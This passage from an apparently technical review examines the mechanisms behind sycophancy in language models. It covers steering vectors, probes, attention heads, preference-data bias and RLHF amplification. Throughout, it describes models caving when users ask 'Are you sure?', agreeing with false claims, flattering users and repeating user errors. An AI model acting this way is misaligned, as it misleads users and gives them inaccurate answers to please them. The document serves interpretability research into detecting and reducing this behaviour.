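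Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found another link between a claim made once and pressure over several turns. They built a steering vector from trivia prompts in which a supposedly verified source endorsed an answer. Adding it during conversations in which a user kept asserting a false premise raised the rate of giving in from 39% to 91% in GPT-OSS-20B and from 45% to 63% in Qwen3.5-27B. Three other models showed smaller increases that could be noise, and all these figures come from the most effective setting that Kumar and Chopra tried. The result fits the overlap between one-turn and two-turn proposals, but it doesn't extend to "Are you sure?", because the user in these conversations keeps supplying the false claim.

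### Steering against caving

Genadi and colleagues tried to reduce caving. They challenged Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" after each answer and trained probes to detect when a model had switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. They then steered different parts of each model against the directions the probes had found. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that became wrong.

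| Part of the model steered | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Selected attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Small networks within layers | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1 | 42.7 |

A probe on Gemma's residual stream detected the behaviour with 99.6% accuracy, but intervening there did little to change it. Steering worked best in a small group of heads in the middle layers.

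The improvement is much more convincing in Llama than in Gemma. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions. If that is the size, Gemma would have dropped 35 of 86 correct answers before steering and 31 of 90 after it, while Llama would have dropped 44 of 85 before and 21 of 84 after. These inferred counts also suggest that steering did not simply make the models keep their first answers. When challenged, Gemma would have corrected 29 initially wrong answers after steering, up from 19, and Llama 18, down only slightly from 20.

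Genadi and colleagues also found that while Gemma wrote its second answer, the 32 attention heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the user's doubt and the model's own apology. The 32 with the least accurate probes spread their attention across the conversation. Heads that pass on information about the user's doubt are a plausible cause of caving, but attention patterns alone don't show what a head contributes.

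A model might also cave because it attends to its own apology. After writing "You are absolutely correct to question me!", it might change its answer partly to be consistent with those words. In one example, though, the steered model wrote that sentence, apologised, and then repeated its correct answer about dinosaurs. Chen and colleagues' models could not apologise first, because the prompt already contained the start of the reply and left only the answer to fill in. The heads that the researchers found may therefore explain only part of why models cave in ordinary conversation.

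### A caving direction that disappeared

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction in the models' activations that would predict caving before the second reply begins. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions and challenged each answer with four different objections, none of which suggested another answer. They then compared activations from cases where the model switched to a wrong answer with those from cases where it kept its original answer.

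In a pilot on Qwen with 26 cases of each kind, the direction separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.81. When Aamir and Bin Adil tested it on questions they hadn't used to build it, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance.

The first figure was high because the test cases had helped to define the direction. Suppose that x is the activation for one of 26 cases of caving, and that w is the average for caving minus the average for holding firm. Since x makes up 1/26 of the first average, its score x·w includes the term:

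|x|² / 26

This term is always positive, and the corresponding term for a case of holding firm is always negative, so the scores move apart even if the labels are meaningless. The effect can be large with 52 cases and 1,536 numbers per activation.

To guard against this, Aamir and Bin Adil leave out all the conversations about a question at once during validation, because those conversations share most of their text. They repeat the analysis with shuffled labels to find out what score chance can produce. They also check that the same method can detect a known difference, which is whether the prompt contains an objection. They decided in advance that a usable direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70. The table gives the results from the full sample.

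| AUROC | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Same cases used to build and test the direction | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| New questions, best layer | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Threshold from shuffled labels | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Known difference: objection present or absent | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Neither model came near 0.70, so Aamir and Bin Adil didn't test whether the direction had a causal effect. The method works, since it scored perfectly at telling whether a prompt contains an objection, but that is much easier than predicting whether the objection will succeed. The result rules out a strong linear signal at the last token before the reply in these two very small models, though signals could still exist in individual heads, in larger models, or later in the reply.

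Timing may explain much of the contrast with the 99.6% accuracy that Genadi and colleagues reported. Their labelled examples include the model's second answer, so the probes may have detected the wording of a retraction. Aamir and Bin Adil used their direction to predict caving before the model had written anything.

Their null result doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' findings either. The patching experiment compared the model before and after an objection, using only cases where the model gave in. It identified heads through which a successful objection acts, but it didn't test why the same objection succeeds on one question and fails on another.

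A blog post by haliseker, *Can Reasoning Models Think Their Way Out of Sycophancy?*, reports a similar problem in two models that reason at length before answering. The user disagreed with the model's judgement on a moral dilemma, so the test mixes caving with opinion conformity. A probe appeared to predict whether the model would switch sides, with an AUROC of 0.788, but knowing only which dilemma was used gave 0.783. After haliseker removed the differences between dilemmas, a linear probe scored only 0.54. A probe read at the end of the model's reasoning reached 0.702, so part of the decision may form while the model reasons. Several steering methods looked effective in pilots with 15 to 29 cases but failed with about 130.

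### Different objections work on different models

In Aamir and Bin Adil's experiment, different objections worked best in different cases, which one might not expect if caving had a single mechanism. The table shows how often each objection led the models to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The figures in brackets also count replies in which the model dropped its answer without choosing another, which fits the broader definition of caving.

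| Objection | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 49.7% (52.2%) | 37.8% (52.4%) |
| Everyone else disagrees | 42.1% (43.4%) | 45.1% (48.8%) |
| The user is an expert | 37.7% (39.6%) | 37.2% (44.5%) |
| The answer upset the user | 37.7% (37.7%) | 52.4% (59.8%) |

Simple doubt changed the most answers in Qwen, and an emotional appeal changed the most in Llama. The same pattern appears when the two are compared question by question. In Qwen, 32 answers changed only under simple doubt and 13 only under the emotional appeal. In Llama, 32 changed only under the emotional appeal and 8 only under simple doubt. Both differences remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

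The reversal is smaller if withdrawn answers count as caving. Llama often responded to "Are you sure?" by withdrawing its answer without offering a new one, so counting these cases moves simple doubt from third place to second. The emotional appeal still ranks first in Llama and last in Qwen.

This is weak evidence about mechanisms, because two models could cave through the same process but have learned from their training data to treat different remarks as reasons to reconsider. It does mean that benchmarks that each use a different fixed objection can rank the same models differently.

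The measured rate of caving depends on how answers are graded. If the correct answer is Mars and the model replies "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus", a program that only searches for "Mars" marks the reply as correct. Aamir and Bin Adil found that this kind of grading underestimated caving by about 18 percentage points in Qwen and 24 in Llama.

### Mistakes that the user takes for granted

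Error mimicry resembles following a stated answer because the false information is in the prompt. But the mistake is only background to the user's request, so the model has to interrupt its task to correct it. No published experiment appears to have changed a model's activations and compared the effect on mimicry with the effect on following stated answers or caving.

The way a user presents a falsehood affects whether models correct it. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) presented 25 falsehoods to Minerva-7B, a small open model, in five ways. The model often corrected a falsehood when asked to, but it corrected only 3 of the 25 when they appeared only as assumptions in a question.

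A model may also repeat a user's mistake because it failed to detect it. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used real questions from Reddit, half of which rested on a false assumption. When asked directly whether each question was sound, four models distinguished sound questions from flawed ones with an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.67, and a fifth did worse than chance. A study of mimicry therefore needs to check that the model can recognise the error, as Sharma and colleagues did with their misattributed poems.

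Two causal studies examine behavior close to error mimicry but don't treat it as sycophancy. In *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2 questions that assumed a false detail, such as the wrong year for Einstein's Nobel Prize. They included only facts the model could state when asked directly, yet the 13-billion-parameter version answered only 24.3% of one set of these questions correctly.

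Yuan and colleagues looked for the heads responsible by replacing the false detail with a meaningless placeholder and copying each head's output from that run into the original one. A few heads, mostly in the first half of the 7-billion-parameter model, had much larger effects than the rest. Restricting about 1% of the heads raised accuracy by nearly 20%. Like Chen and colleagues' opinion heads, these heads act early and respond to false content from the user. But Yuan and colleagues studied an older model and didn't test what happens when the user states an answer, so the resemblance doesn't show that the same heads are involved.

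*Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied requests for work that contain a factual mistake. When asked to describe the features of the Tesla Model S at its 2008 launch, DeepSeek-V3.2 pointed out that the car reached customers in 2012. It described a 2008 debut when the user also said they were writing a literature review, asked for formal prose and told the model to stick to the outline.

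This kind of framing reportedly suppressed between 19% and 90% of corrections in eight models. A correction counted as suppressed if any of up to ten versions of the request succeeded. In a separate test with one combined set of instructions, GPT-5.1 accepted 30% of the false premises outright, far below the 90% in the main results.

Instructions mattered much more than information about the user. Averaged over six models, an instruction to stick to the task raised outright acceptance of the false premises by 10.1 percentage points, while a background such as "I'm a grad student" raised it by 0.4 points. Chen, Lin and colleagues therefore distinguish this behaviour from sycophancy, which they attribute to social pressure. Some error mimicry may just be the model following an instruction not to add comments.

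They also argue that the model registers the error even when it doesn't correct it, because activations at the false claim were almost identical with and without the task instructions. But these models process text from left to right, so instructions that come after the claim can't affect the activations at the claim. In their examples, the instruction to stick to the task comes last, so the similarity is partly guaranteed. It is weak evidence of whether the model is still using what it registered when it writes its reply.

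Their steering experiment is stronger evidence that the model could have corrected the mistakes. They subtracted activations for the full requests from activations for the bare questions and added the resulting vector to Qwen3.5-9B at a middle layer. The model then corrected 58.2% of 134 premises it had previously left uncorrected. In a smaller comparison, it corrected only 10% with a random vector.

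But the vector contains every difference between a bare question and a detailed request, so it may work partly by weakening the instruction to avoid comments. The vector also reduced accuracy on a general test of knowledge and reasoning from 77.6% to 61.0%. Chen, Lin and colleagues didn't measure its effect on caving to "Are you sure?" or on following a wrong answer the user states.

A direct test could use the same fact in all three settings. A user could say they think Dickens wrote *Wuthering Heights* and ask who did, ask "Are you sure?" after the model names Emily Brontë, or ask about Dickens's use of the moors in the novel. Researchers could then silence the opinion heads and see which errors disappear. The last case, mimicry, would be the hardest to score, because a model can write several paragraphs about the moors without naming an author. That omission might reflect deference, obedience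 or a failure to notice the mistake.

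## Why can one steering vector shift several forms at once?

The best argument for a common mechanism is that researchers can often make a model more or less sycophantic in general by adding a single vector to its activations. But one vector could change both agreement and praise even if they came from unrelated processes, because a vector can combine several separate directions. The usual ways of building a "sycophancy" vector tend to produce such combinations. A vector built from one form alone that also changed the others would be better evidence, but so far researchers have found only hints of this.

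### Two kinds of sycophancy vector

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built an early and influential steering vector for sycophancy. They took 1,000 two-choice questions in which users describe themselves and their views on politics or language research. They made two copies of each question, one ending with the letter of the answer that matched the user's view and one ending with the other letter. They recorded the residual stream at the letter, averaged the differences between the paired copies, and added the result to the model's activations while it wrote new replies.

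The examples covered only opinion conformity and contained no compliments, but the vector also changed free-form answers. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, the steered model called it a great idea. With the vector subtracted, it warned about sugar and fat. The vector also made the model more sympathetic to a user's belief in healing crystals, which is closer to a false factual claim. Such transfer would be expected if the forms had something in common.

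The effects were small, however. GPT-4 scored the free-form answers from 0 to 10 on how much they put agreeing with the user ahead of honesty. The average score for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 rose from 0.58 to 1.26 with the vector added and fell to 0.26 with it subtracted. The scale also mentioned wanting to "sound good to the user", so compliments could have raised the score. On new two-choice questions, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the sycophantic answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering. Subtracting the vector lowered this to 0.56, but adding the vector also lowered the probability, to 0.60.

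Panickssery and colleagues also tested the vector on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. In the larger model, subtracting the vector raised the average probability of the correct answer by 0.02, and adding it lowered it by 0.03. This is weak evidence that a vector built from opinions affects factual answers. The questions don't state a user's belief, so the test doesn't measure whether the model agrees with a user's wrong answer.

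Other researchers have built "sycophancy" vectors from different behaviour. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) uses 100 questions in which the user states a false belief, and contrasts answers that endorse the belief with answers that correct it. Baez and colleagues found that factual and opinion sycophancy had nearly unrelated directions in Llama-3.1-8B, so in a model like that the two "sycophancy" vectors might have little in common.

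Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced a broader kind of steering vector, the persona vector, in 2025. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as an automated process that turns a written description of a trait into contrasting responses and filters them. The vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) reused the sycophancy data and based its judge's instructions on the original ones, which define a sycophantic response as one that pleases the user through "excessive agreement, praise, and validation" and require a single score from 0 to 100. That score wouldn't show whether a vector had lowered it by reducing compliments, agreement or both.

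### What a mixed vector can do

Suppose that a model has one direction for agreement, a, and another for praise, p. They are at right angles, and each has length 1. A researcher collects replies that both agree and flatter, subtracts the average for neutral replies, and rescales the result to length 1:

m = (a + p) / √2

Steering adds αm to the residual stream. The shift along each of the original directions is then:

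αm·a = αm·p = α/√2 ≈ 0.71α

A vector that mixes agreement and praise equally moves each by 1.41 at steering strength α = 2. At α = 2.83, it moves each by 2, as far as a separate vector of strength 2 would. This model has two independent processes by construction, yet the mixed vector looks like a general control for sycophancy. An equal mix of six independent forms would still move each by 0.41α.

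The mix of agreement and praise in a steering vector depends on the examples used to compute it. Suppose 80% of the sycophantic replies agree with the user, 40% flatter them, and the comparison replies do neither. The difference in means is then 0.8a + 0.4p, where a is the agreement direction and p is the praise direction. If a and p are orthogonal and equal in length, steering with this vector moves activations twice as far along a as along p. A dataset with the percentages reversed would give 0.4a + 0.8p, and the cosine between the two vectors would be 0.8. A researcher who compared them might take them for the same sycophancy direction.

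Removing the mixed vector m can be just as misleading. If an activation measures 3 along a and 1 along p, projecting out m leaves 1 and −1. Both values fall by 2, so both behaviours may weaken even though they have no common source. Vennemeyer and colleagues avoided this problem by varying praise and agreement independently.

### Why averaging works even with vague labels

There is also a mathematical reason to expect these vectors to work. Nora Belrose gives it in EleutherAI's *diff in means*, a post from a non-profit AI research group. A researcher labels some examples as sycophantic and others as not. The labels may contain errors, or the model may use a concept that only partly matches them. Suppose that the model reads its own concept from an activation x through a linear score:

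η(x) = β·x + c

The researcher doesn't know β. Belrose assumes only that this score predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess would. If δ is the average activation for the sycophantic examples minus the average for the others, it follows that:

β·δ > 0

The quantity β·δ is the average score of the sycophantic examples minus that of the other group. If it were zero or negative, the score would predict no better than a constant guess under the usual measures of prediction error. Adding a positive multiple of δ therefore raises every score that meets the assumption. Adding any other vector would lower at least one such score or leave it unchanged. This makes δ the safest choice for someone who doesn't know which score the model uses.

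The theorem justifies using a difference in means when the labels are imperfect, but more than one score can fit the same labels. In the mixed example, δ is proportional to a + p, so a score for agreement and a score for praise both satisfy the inequality, and the theorem predicts that steering will raise both. If the sycophantic replies are also longer or more apologetic, and the model has linear scores for those properties, steering should raise those scores too, as a side effect.

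Buchan's steering vector may be an example. It reduced both sycophantic agreement and agreement with true statements, and the two reductions differed by 74.6 percentage points. A random vector tested on some of the same items produced a difference of only 7.3 points, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the pattern.

Even for a single concept, the guarantee covers only the sign of the change in the linear score. It sets no minimum size for the change and doesn't cover the effect on later layers. It also assumes that the researcher knows the true averages. With few examples, the estimated difference between them can be mostly noise, as it was in Aamir and Bin Adil's pilot.

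### Controlling sycophancy and explaining it

A vector that changes a behaviour may carry only part of what normally produces that behaviour. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu tested this with a persona direction for sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering against the direction lowered the average sycophancy score on 64 questions from 80.2 to 38.7. They then measured how much of the ordinary difference between a sycophantic instruction and its opposite lay along that direction.

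They ran the model with the sycophantic instruction and replaced part of its layer-20 activation with values from a matching run with the opposite instruction. They then measured how much this reduced the model's preference for a stored sycophantic answer over a normal one.

| Part of the activation replaced | Share of the instruction's effect removed |
|---|---|
| The persona direction | 29.7% |
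| Everything except that direction | 48.5% |
| All of it | 80.8% |

The rest of the activation mattered more than the persona direction, though a single direction can sometimes matter much more than this one did. The same researchers tested refusals of harmful requests by ablating the connections that support a refusal direction, then restoring only the model's normal value along that direction. This recovered 94.2% of the lost signal. The two tests differ, so the comparison is rough.

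The researchers also traced the connections between the model's components. A set of 2,998 connections carried almost the full effect of steering, lowering the score to 39.4. Reproducing ordinary sycophancy needed far more connections. When the model kept 9,776 from its sycophantic run, chosen for their effect on the output, the score was only 27.4, and with about 100,000 it was 75.1. The steering set covers only the later part of the network, so the sizes aren't directly comparable, but steering seems to use fewer connections than the natural behaviour does. Every form of sycophancy could still share the broader process, but the experiment didn't test this because it didn't score the forms separately.

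### Three supposed motives for agreeing

In *Gotta Catch them all* (July 2026), Jain and colleagues divided sycophancy by motive rather than by form. They proposed that a model might accommodate someone out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. A model could praise an essay for any of these reasons, and a model seeking approval could praise, agree or back down.

Jain and colleagues induced the motives in Gemma-2-9B with system prompts, the instructions that a model receives before a conversation. Three prompts each described a character for the model to play, and a fourth described someone balanced and honest. GPT-4o-mini wrote 948 social-pressure situations, such as a manager asking an employee to approve a misleading report. They gave the model each situation under each of the four prompts. In behavioural tests, they added a fifth character who put accuracy first.

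A language model rated each reply for agreement and flattery on a scale from 0 to 1 and predicted which of the five characters had written it.

| Character | Agreement | Flattery | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0.92 | 0.68 | 48.6% |
| Approval-seeking | 0.95 | 0.82 | 72.0% |
| Conflict-avoiding | 0.90 | 0.52 | 18.7% |
| Balanced and honest | 0.39 | 0.14 | 57.3% |

The three sycophantic characters agreed about equally often but flattered to different degrees. This fits the idea that praise can vary separately from agreement. However, the approval-seeking prompt asked for charm and enthusiasm, so more flattery was to be expected.

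The probes that perfectly separated the motives read the last token of the prompt, after the model had processed the character description, so they could have detected the description rather than anything resembling a motive.

To rule this out, Jain and colleagues wrote 80 situations without character descriptions. They intended a vulnerable person seeking reassurance to trigger warmth, a chance of social reward to trigger approval-seeking, and a hostile person to trigger conflict avoidance. New probes separated the three motives with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But each motive had its own kind of situation, so the probes may only have learned to tell vulnerable people from hostile ones.

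A more informative test is to apply the original probes to the new situations. At layer 18, they performed at about chance (33.3%). When the researchers standardised each set of activations separately, accuracy rose to 58.3% at layer 18 and was 81.7% at layer 22. The character descriptions and the situations therefore seem to produce something in common, although it could just be a warm, excited or tense tone.

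The strongest support for a common mechanism comes from comparing the three sycophantic characters with the honest one. For each situation, Jain and colleagues subtracted the honest character's activation from that of each sycophantic character. The leading directions in the three sets of differences were almost parallel and accounted for about 40% of the variation. At layer 18, the average differences had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.63 to 0.87.

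Some of this similarity comes from subtracting the same thing each time. Let x and y be the parts of the activation specific to two of the motives, and b the part specific to the honest character. If all three are at right angles and equally long, then:

cos(x − b, y − b) = |b|² / (|x|² + |b|²) = 1/2

The vectors for two motives with nothing in common would have a cosine of 0.5, and a longer b would raise it. All three system prompts also described someone who changes their position under social pressure. The shared direction may therefore represent a general tendency to accommodate people, or the absence of an instruction to be honest.

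Removing the directions changed little. Jain and colleagues took out up to 32 leading directions for each motive and measured the change in the model's next-token predictions. They compared this with the change from zeroing the layer's entire output, using random directions as a baseline:

necessity = (removal − random) / (zeroing − random)

The result stayed below 0.07 for every motive. The motives largely shared their leading directions, so the removal probably affected both what they had in common and what separated them, neither of which appears to be a bottleneck.

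But zeroing a whole layer does severe damage, so even an important change in agreement could look small on this scale. The researchers also removed the directions only at the last token of one layer at a time, so later layers could still get the character description from earlier tokens. In the opposite test, adding eight directions to the honest character's run reproduced 98% of the shift for approval-seeking. The results for the other two motives varied too much between situations to be reliable.

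Most of the attention heads were shared too. Of the 96 tested, 26 were selective for the warm character, meaning that silencing them affected it at least 1.5 times as much as the other two characters. None was selective for either of the others. The warm character's predictions may be easier to disrupt, since silencing the top ten heads together also affected that character most.

Shared heads and a large common direction suggest that one process can serve several motives. But the study used only one model and didn't test whether steering along the common direction changes praise and agreement together.

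### Steering through roles and emotions

Different vectors can also reduce the same form of sycophancy. Kelkar and colleagues compared a contrastive sycophancy vector with vectors for general roles, including Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate, on philosophical questions where the user had stated an opinion. The role vectors came from an existing library and weren't designed to reduce sycophancy. Each was the model's average activation in the role minus its average as an ordinary assistant.

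The three role vectors reduced the model's preference for the user's answer 68% as much as the contrastive vector did in Gemma 2 27B and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. But the role vectors were nearly at right angles to the contrastive one, with cosines below 0.17 in absolute value. In Gemma, the cosines for these three roles were zero or slightly positive, so adding a role vector either didn't shift the model's activations along the contrastive direction or shifted them slightly towards sycophancy. The model still became less sycophantic, so the effect must have come from other directions.

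The result is more convincing in Gemma than in Qwen. Random vectors of the same strength had little effect in Gemma, but in Qwen they also reduced sycophancy on average. The role vectors' effects in Qwen were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average, so part of those effects may have come simply from disturbing the model.

The role names also did not reliably indicate what the vectors did. Steering towards Peacekeeper, Pacifist or Collaborator barely increased sycophancy in Gemma. Adding the Scientist or Contrarian vector reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen, subtracting either one reduced it.

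All of this concerns opinion conformity. Kelkar and colleagues also tested Qwen on eight true and eight false factual claims. It answered all sixteen correctly without steering and under the Skeptic and Judge vectors, so the test could not show whether the vectors reduce agreement with false claims.

Steering with emotion directions complicates the idea that approval-seeking is the common cause. In Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, steering towards happiness, love and pride makes the model validate false or doubtful claims more often. Steering towards approval-seeking and people-pleasing does too, but that direction overlaps heavily with the positive-emotion direction. With the overlap removed, the people-pleasing direction reduces sycophancy, while the positive-emotion direction still increases it.

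The people-pleasing vector was therefore a mixture, and its people-pleasing part didn't cause the effect. The tests included delusions, pseudoscience, bad business ideas and flawed code, but they used a single sycophancy label for all of them, so they can't show whether warmth affects each form equally.

### A shared tendency with separate parts

A model might have a general tendency to accommodate the user and separate processes that turn it into compliments, agreement or withdrawn answers. This intermediate account fits many of these results. Vennemeyer and colleagues take a similar view in *Sycophantic Praise*. Although their earlier experiments separated praise from agreement, they regard praise and social sycophancy, such as validating the user's feelings, as two measures of one underlying tendency to flatter and affirm. They offer this as an interpretation and don't test it by changing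 activations.

The angle between two directions limits how large their common part can be. In the earlier calculation for facts and opinions, each direction combined a shared part with a part of its own, and the cosine equalled the shared fraction of the squared length. If the same relation holds for praise and agreement, whose cosine is below 0.2, the shared part would make up less than a fifth of the squared length. It would make up most of it for giving in on facts and giving in on opinions in Gemma-3-12B, where the cosine is 0.84.

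A larger common influence on praise and agreement could still act earlier, before the model generates its reply. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu found some support for an early influence. On 300 questions, steering while Qwen2.5-7B processed the prompt closed 54.5% of the gap between sycophantic and non-sycophantic instructions. Steering while it generated the reply closed 21.0%, and doing both closed 74.9%. But the two interventions used different vectors and layers, so timing may not explain the difference.

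The intermediate account is plausible but hard to refute, because some overlap fits almost any result. It makes firmer predictions if the common tendency is taken to drive every form. Weakening that tendency should then reduce praise, biased feedback and error mimicry as well as agreement, while weakening the part specific to praise should leave agreement unchanged. There is fairly good evidence for the second prediction. Testing the first would require taking a vector from one form before the reply begins and scoring each of the other forms separately.

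## Does one bias in preference data explain every form?

Forms of sycophancy with separate mechanisms could still come from a single flaw in the training data. The most commonly suspected flaw is that raters tend to prefer replies that match their own views. A preference model could learn this bias, and training could amplify it. Complimenting users, backing down when challenged and agreeing with false claims would then be different ways of earning the same reward.

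Preference data probably contributes to sycophancy, but a bias towards agreement in that data can't be the whole explanation. Optimising against one preference model raised some forms of sycophancy and lowered others. Some forms also appear before any preference training. In one open model, preference training more than doubled caving, although the preferred responses agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones.

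### What people's choices reward

Sharma and colleagues looked for the bias in the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public set of Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a model that predicts which response people chose:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

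Each φ is 1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α is that feature's weight, and σ turns the sum into a probability.

The model predicted 71.3% of the choices it hadn't seen, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and people also rewarded truthfulness. The effects were small, since no feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%.

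Empathy, friendliness, politeness and optimism have their own weights, and empathy ranks near the top. Each weight measures a feature's effect with the other features held fixed, so the reward for empathy isn't just a reward for agreement. The same data therefore seem to contain at least two preferences that could encourage sycophancy. Praise isn't in the published ranking, so the analysis can't show whether people rewarded it.

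In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested whether people would choose a falsehood over a correction. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The sycophantic replies were unusually persuasive, because the researchers had used a preference model to select each from 4,096 attempts.

The preference model for Claude 2 scored sycophantic replies above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher if it also explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer explained corrections to sycophantic replies, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

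The crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconceptions, and they couldn't look anything up. When they chose the falsehood, it may have convinced them. Being convinced by a falsehood is a different problem from wanting agreement, and better-informed raters might solve it.

### Agreement is often the right answer

People may also prefer agreeable responses because the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study by researchers at Meta, checks for this by grading both how much each response agrees with the user and whether the user's claim is valid. The table shows how the preferred response compared with the alternative.

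| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

On valid factual claims, more agreeable responses had an advantage of about 14 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and hh-rlhf, and 4 in Community Alignment. A bias towards sycophancy should also appear when the user is wrong, but those results vary by dataset. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the advantage was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in hh-rlhf and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

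The people making the choices differed too. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of an open website, hh-rlhf used crowdworkers who imagined they had written the requests, and Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. People therefore don't always prefer unwarranted agreement, and a preference dataset doesn't have to contain that bias.

A model could become sycophantic even if raters never reward a false claim. If most users' claims in the data are true, agreement will correlate with reward, and a preference model may learn the simpler rule that agreement is good. The Meta researchers raise this possibility but didn't train a model on the data to test it.

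### When training amplifies a bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimising against a reward makes a model agree with more false claims. They treat training as an ideal process that makes high-reward responses more likely while keeping the model close to its starting point. For a prompt containing a false belief, their result can take this form:

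new odds of agreeing = old odds × mean(e^βr, agreeing replies) / mean(e^βr, correcting replies)

Here r is the reward and β is the strength of the optimisation. Agreement increases if the ratio of means is above 1. If the ratio is 2.7, a model that agreed 20% of the time before optimisation would agree about 40% of the time afterwards, but one that agreed 1% of the time would agree less than 3% of the time. One bias can therefore have very different effects on two forms of sycophancy if the model starts out more prone to one of them.

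The same formula holds for any behaviour that is either present or absent, including praise. Praise increases if flattering replies earn higher rewards, whatever the reason. The theory therefore explains how training could amplify every form. But each form needs its own reward advantage, and the mathematics doesn't require those advantages to come from one bias.

A mild preference for agreement might not even survive the step from choices to rewards. In the standard model of preferences, the difference between two rewards equals the log-odds that people prefer one response to the other. Suppose that people choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where it is dangerously wrong. The average log-odds are:

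(9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10 ≈ −0.09

The reward would on average favour correction, although agreement wins most of the comparisons.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each factual prompt in a set, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user asked "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested a wrong answer. This is evidence that one reward model can encourage both caving when questioned and following a stated wrong answer, although the models discouraged both on most prompts.

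### Different forms respond differently to optimisation

Sharma and colleagues tested the last step of the single-cause account by optimising against the Claude 2 preference model in two ways. In best-of-N sampling, an early version of Claude wrote up to 32 replies to each prompt, and they kept the one the preference model scored highest. A larger N means stronger optimisation. They also measured sycophancy during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, which used the preference model's scores to train the assistant itself.

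| Form | Best-of-N sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Biased feedback | No decrease reported | Increased |
| Following a stated wrong answer | Decreased | No increase reported |
| Error mimicry | Decreased | Increased |

They didn't measure caving, opinion conformity or excessive praise in these tests.

If the preference model simply rewarded agreement, all three forms should have increased. But the regression suggests that people reward both agreement and truth. Let a be the bonus for agreeing with the user and t the penalty for saying something false. The net reward for sycophancy is then:

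a − t

When a user proposes a wrong answer to a factual question, the bonus for truthfulness (t) may be larger than the bonus for agreement (a). When a user says they love their own poem, praise isn't clearly false, so t is close to zero and even a small a can increase biased feedback. The same bias could therefore increase one form of sycophancy while another decreases. This is a hypothesis, because Sharma and colleagues didn't measure t and a separately for each form.

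A single bias in preference data doesn't explain error mimicry, which fell under best-of-N sampling but rose during reinforcement learning with the same preference model. The difference must come from something other than the preference model, such as the prompts, the starting model or the optimisation method. Knowing what a preference model rewards therefore isn't enough to predict which forms of sycophancy will increase during training.

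The best evidence for a common contribution comes from comparing the ordinary preference model with a "non-sycophantic" version, which Sharma and colleagues made by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation it scored. The ordinary version consistently selected more sycophantic replies, so its choices lost some accuracy or impartiality that a simple instruction could recover. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the replies it selected as the best of 4,096 were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always prefers truthful replies.

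### Sycophancy before preference training

Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy at the start of reinforcement learning, so earlier training probably contributed. According to Yao and colleagues, Perez and colleagues' 2022 study of opinion conformity had already found that large pretrained models agreed with users' stated opinions, and that training on human feedback neither added nor removed this behaviour. However, a later rerun of one of the tests found little or no sycophancy in OpenAI's base models, so learning to predict text doesn't always produce it.

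Yao and colleagues' own experiments suggest that following a stated answer and caving have different origins. They compared models at different stages of training on multiple-choice questions and measured two things. The lead is how strongly a model prefers its own answer to the one the user suggests, and the push is how much of that lead the suggestion removes:

push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

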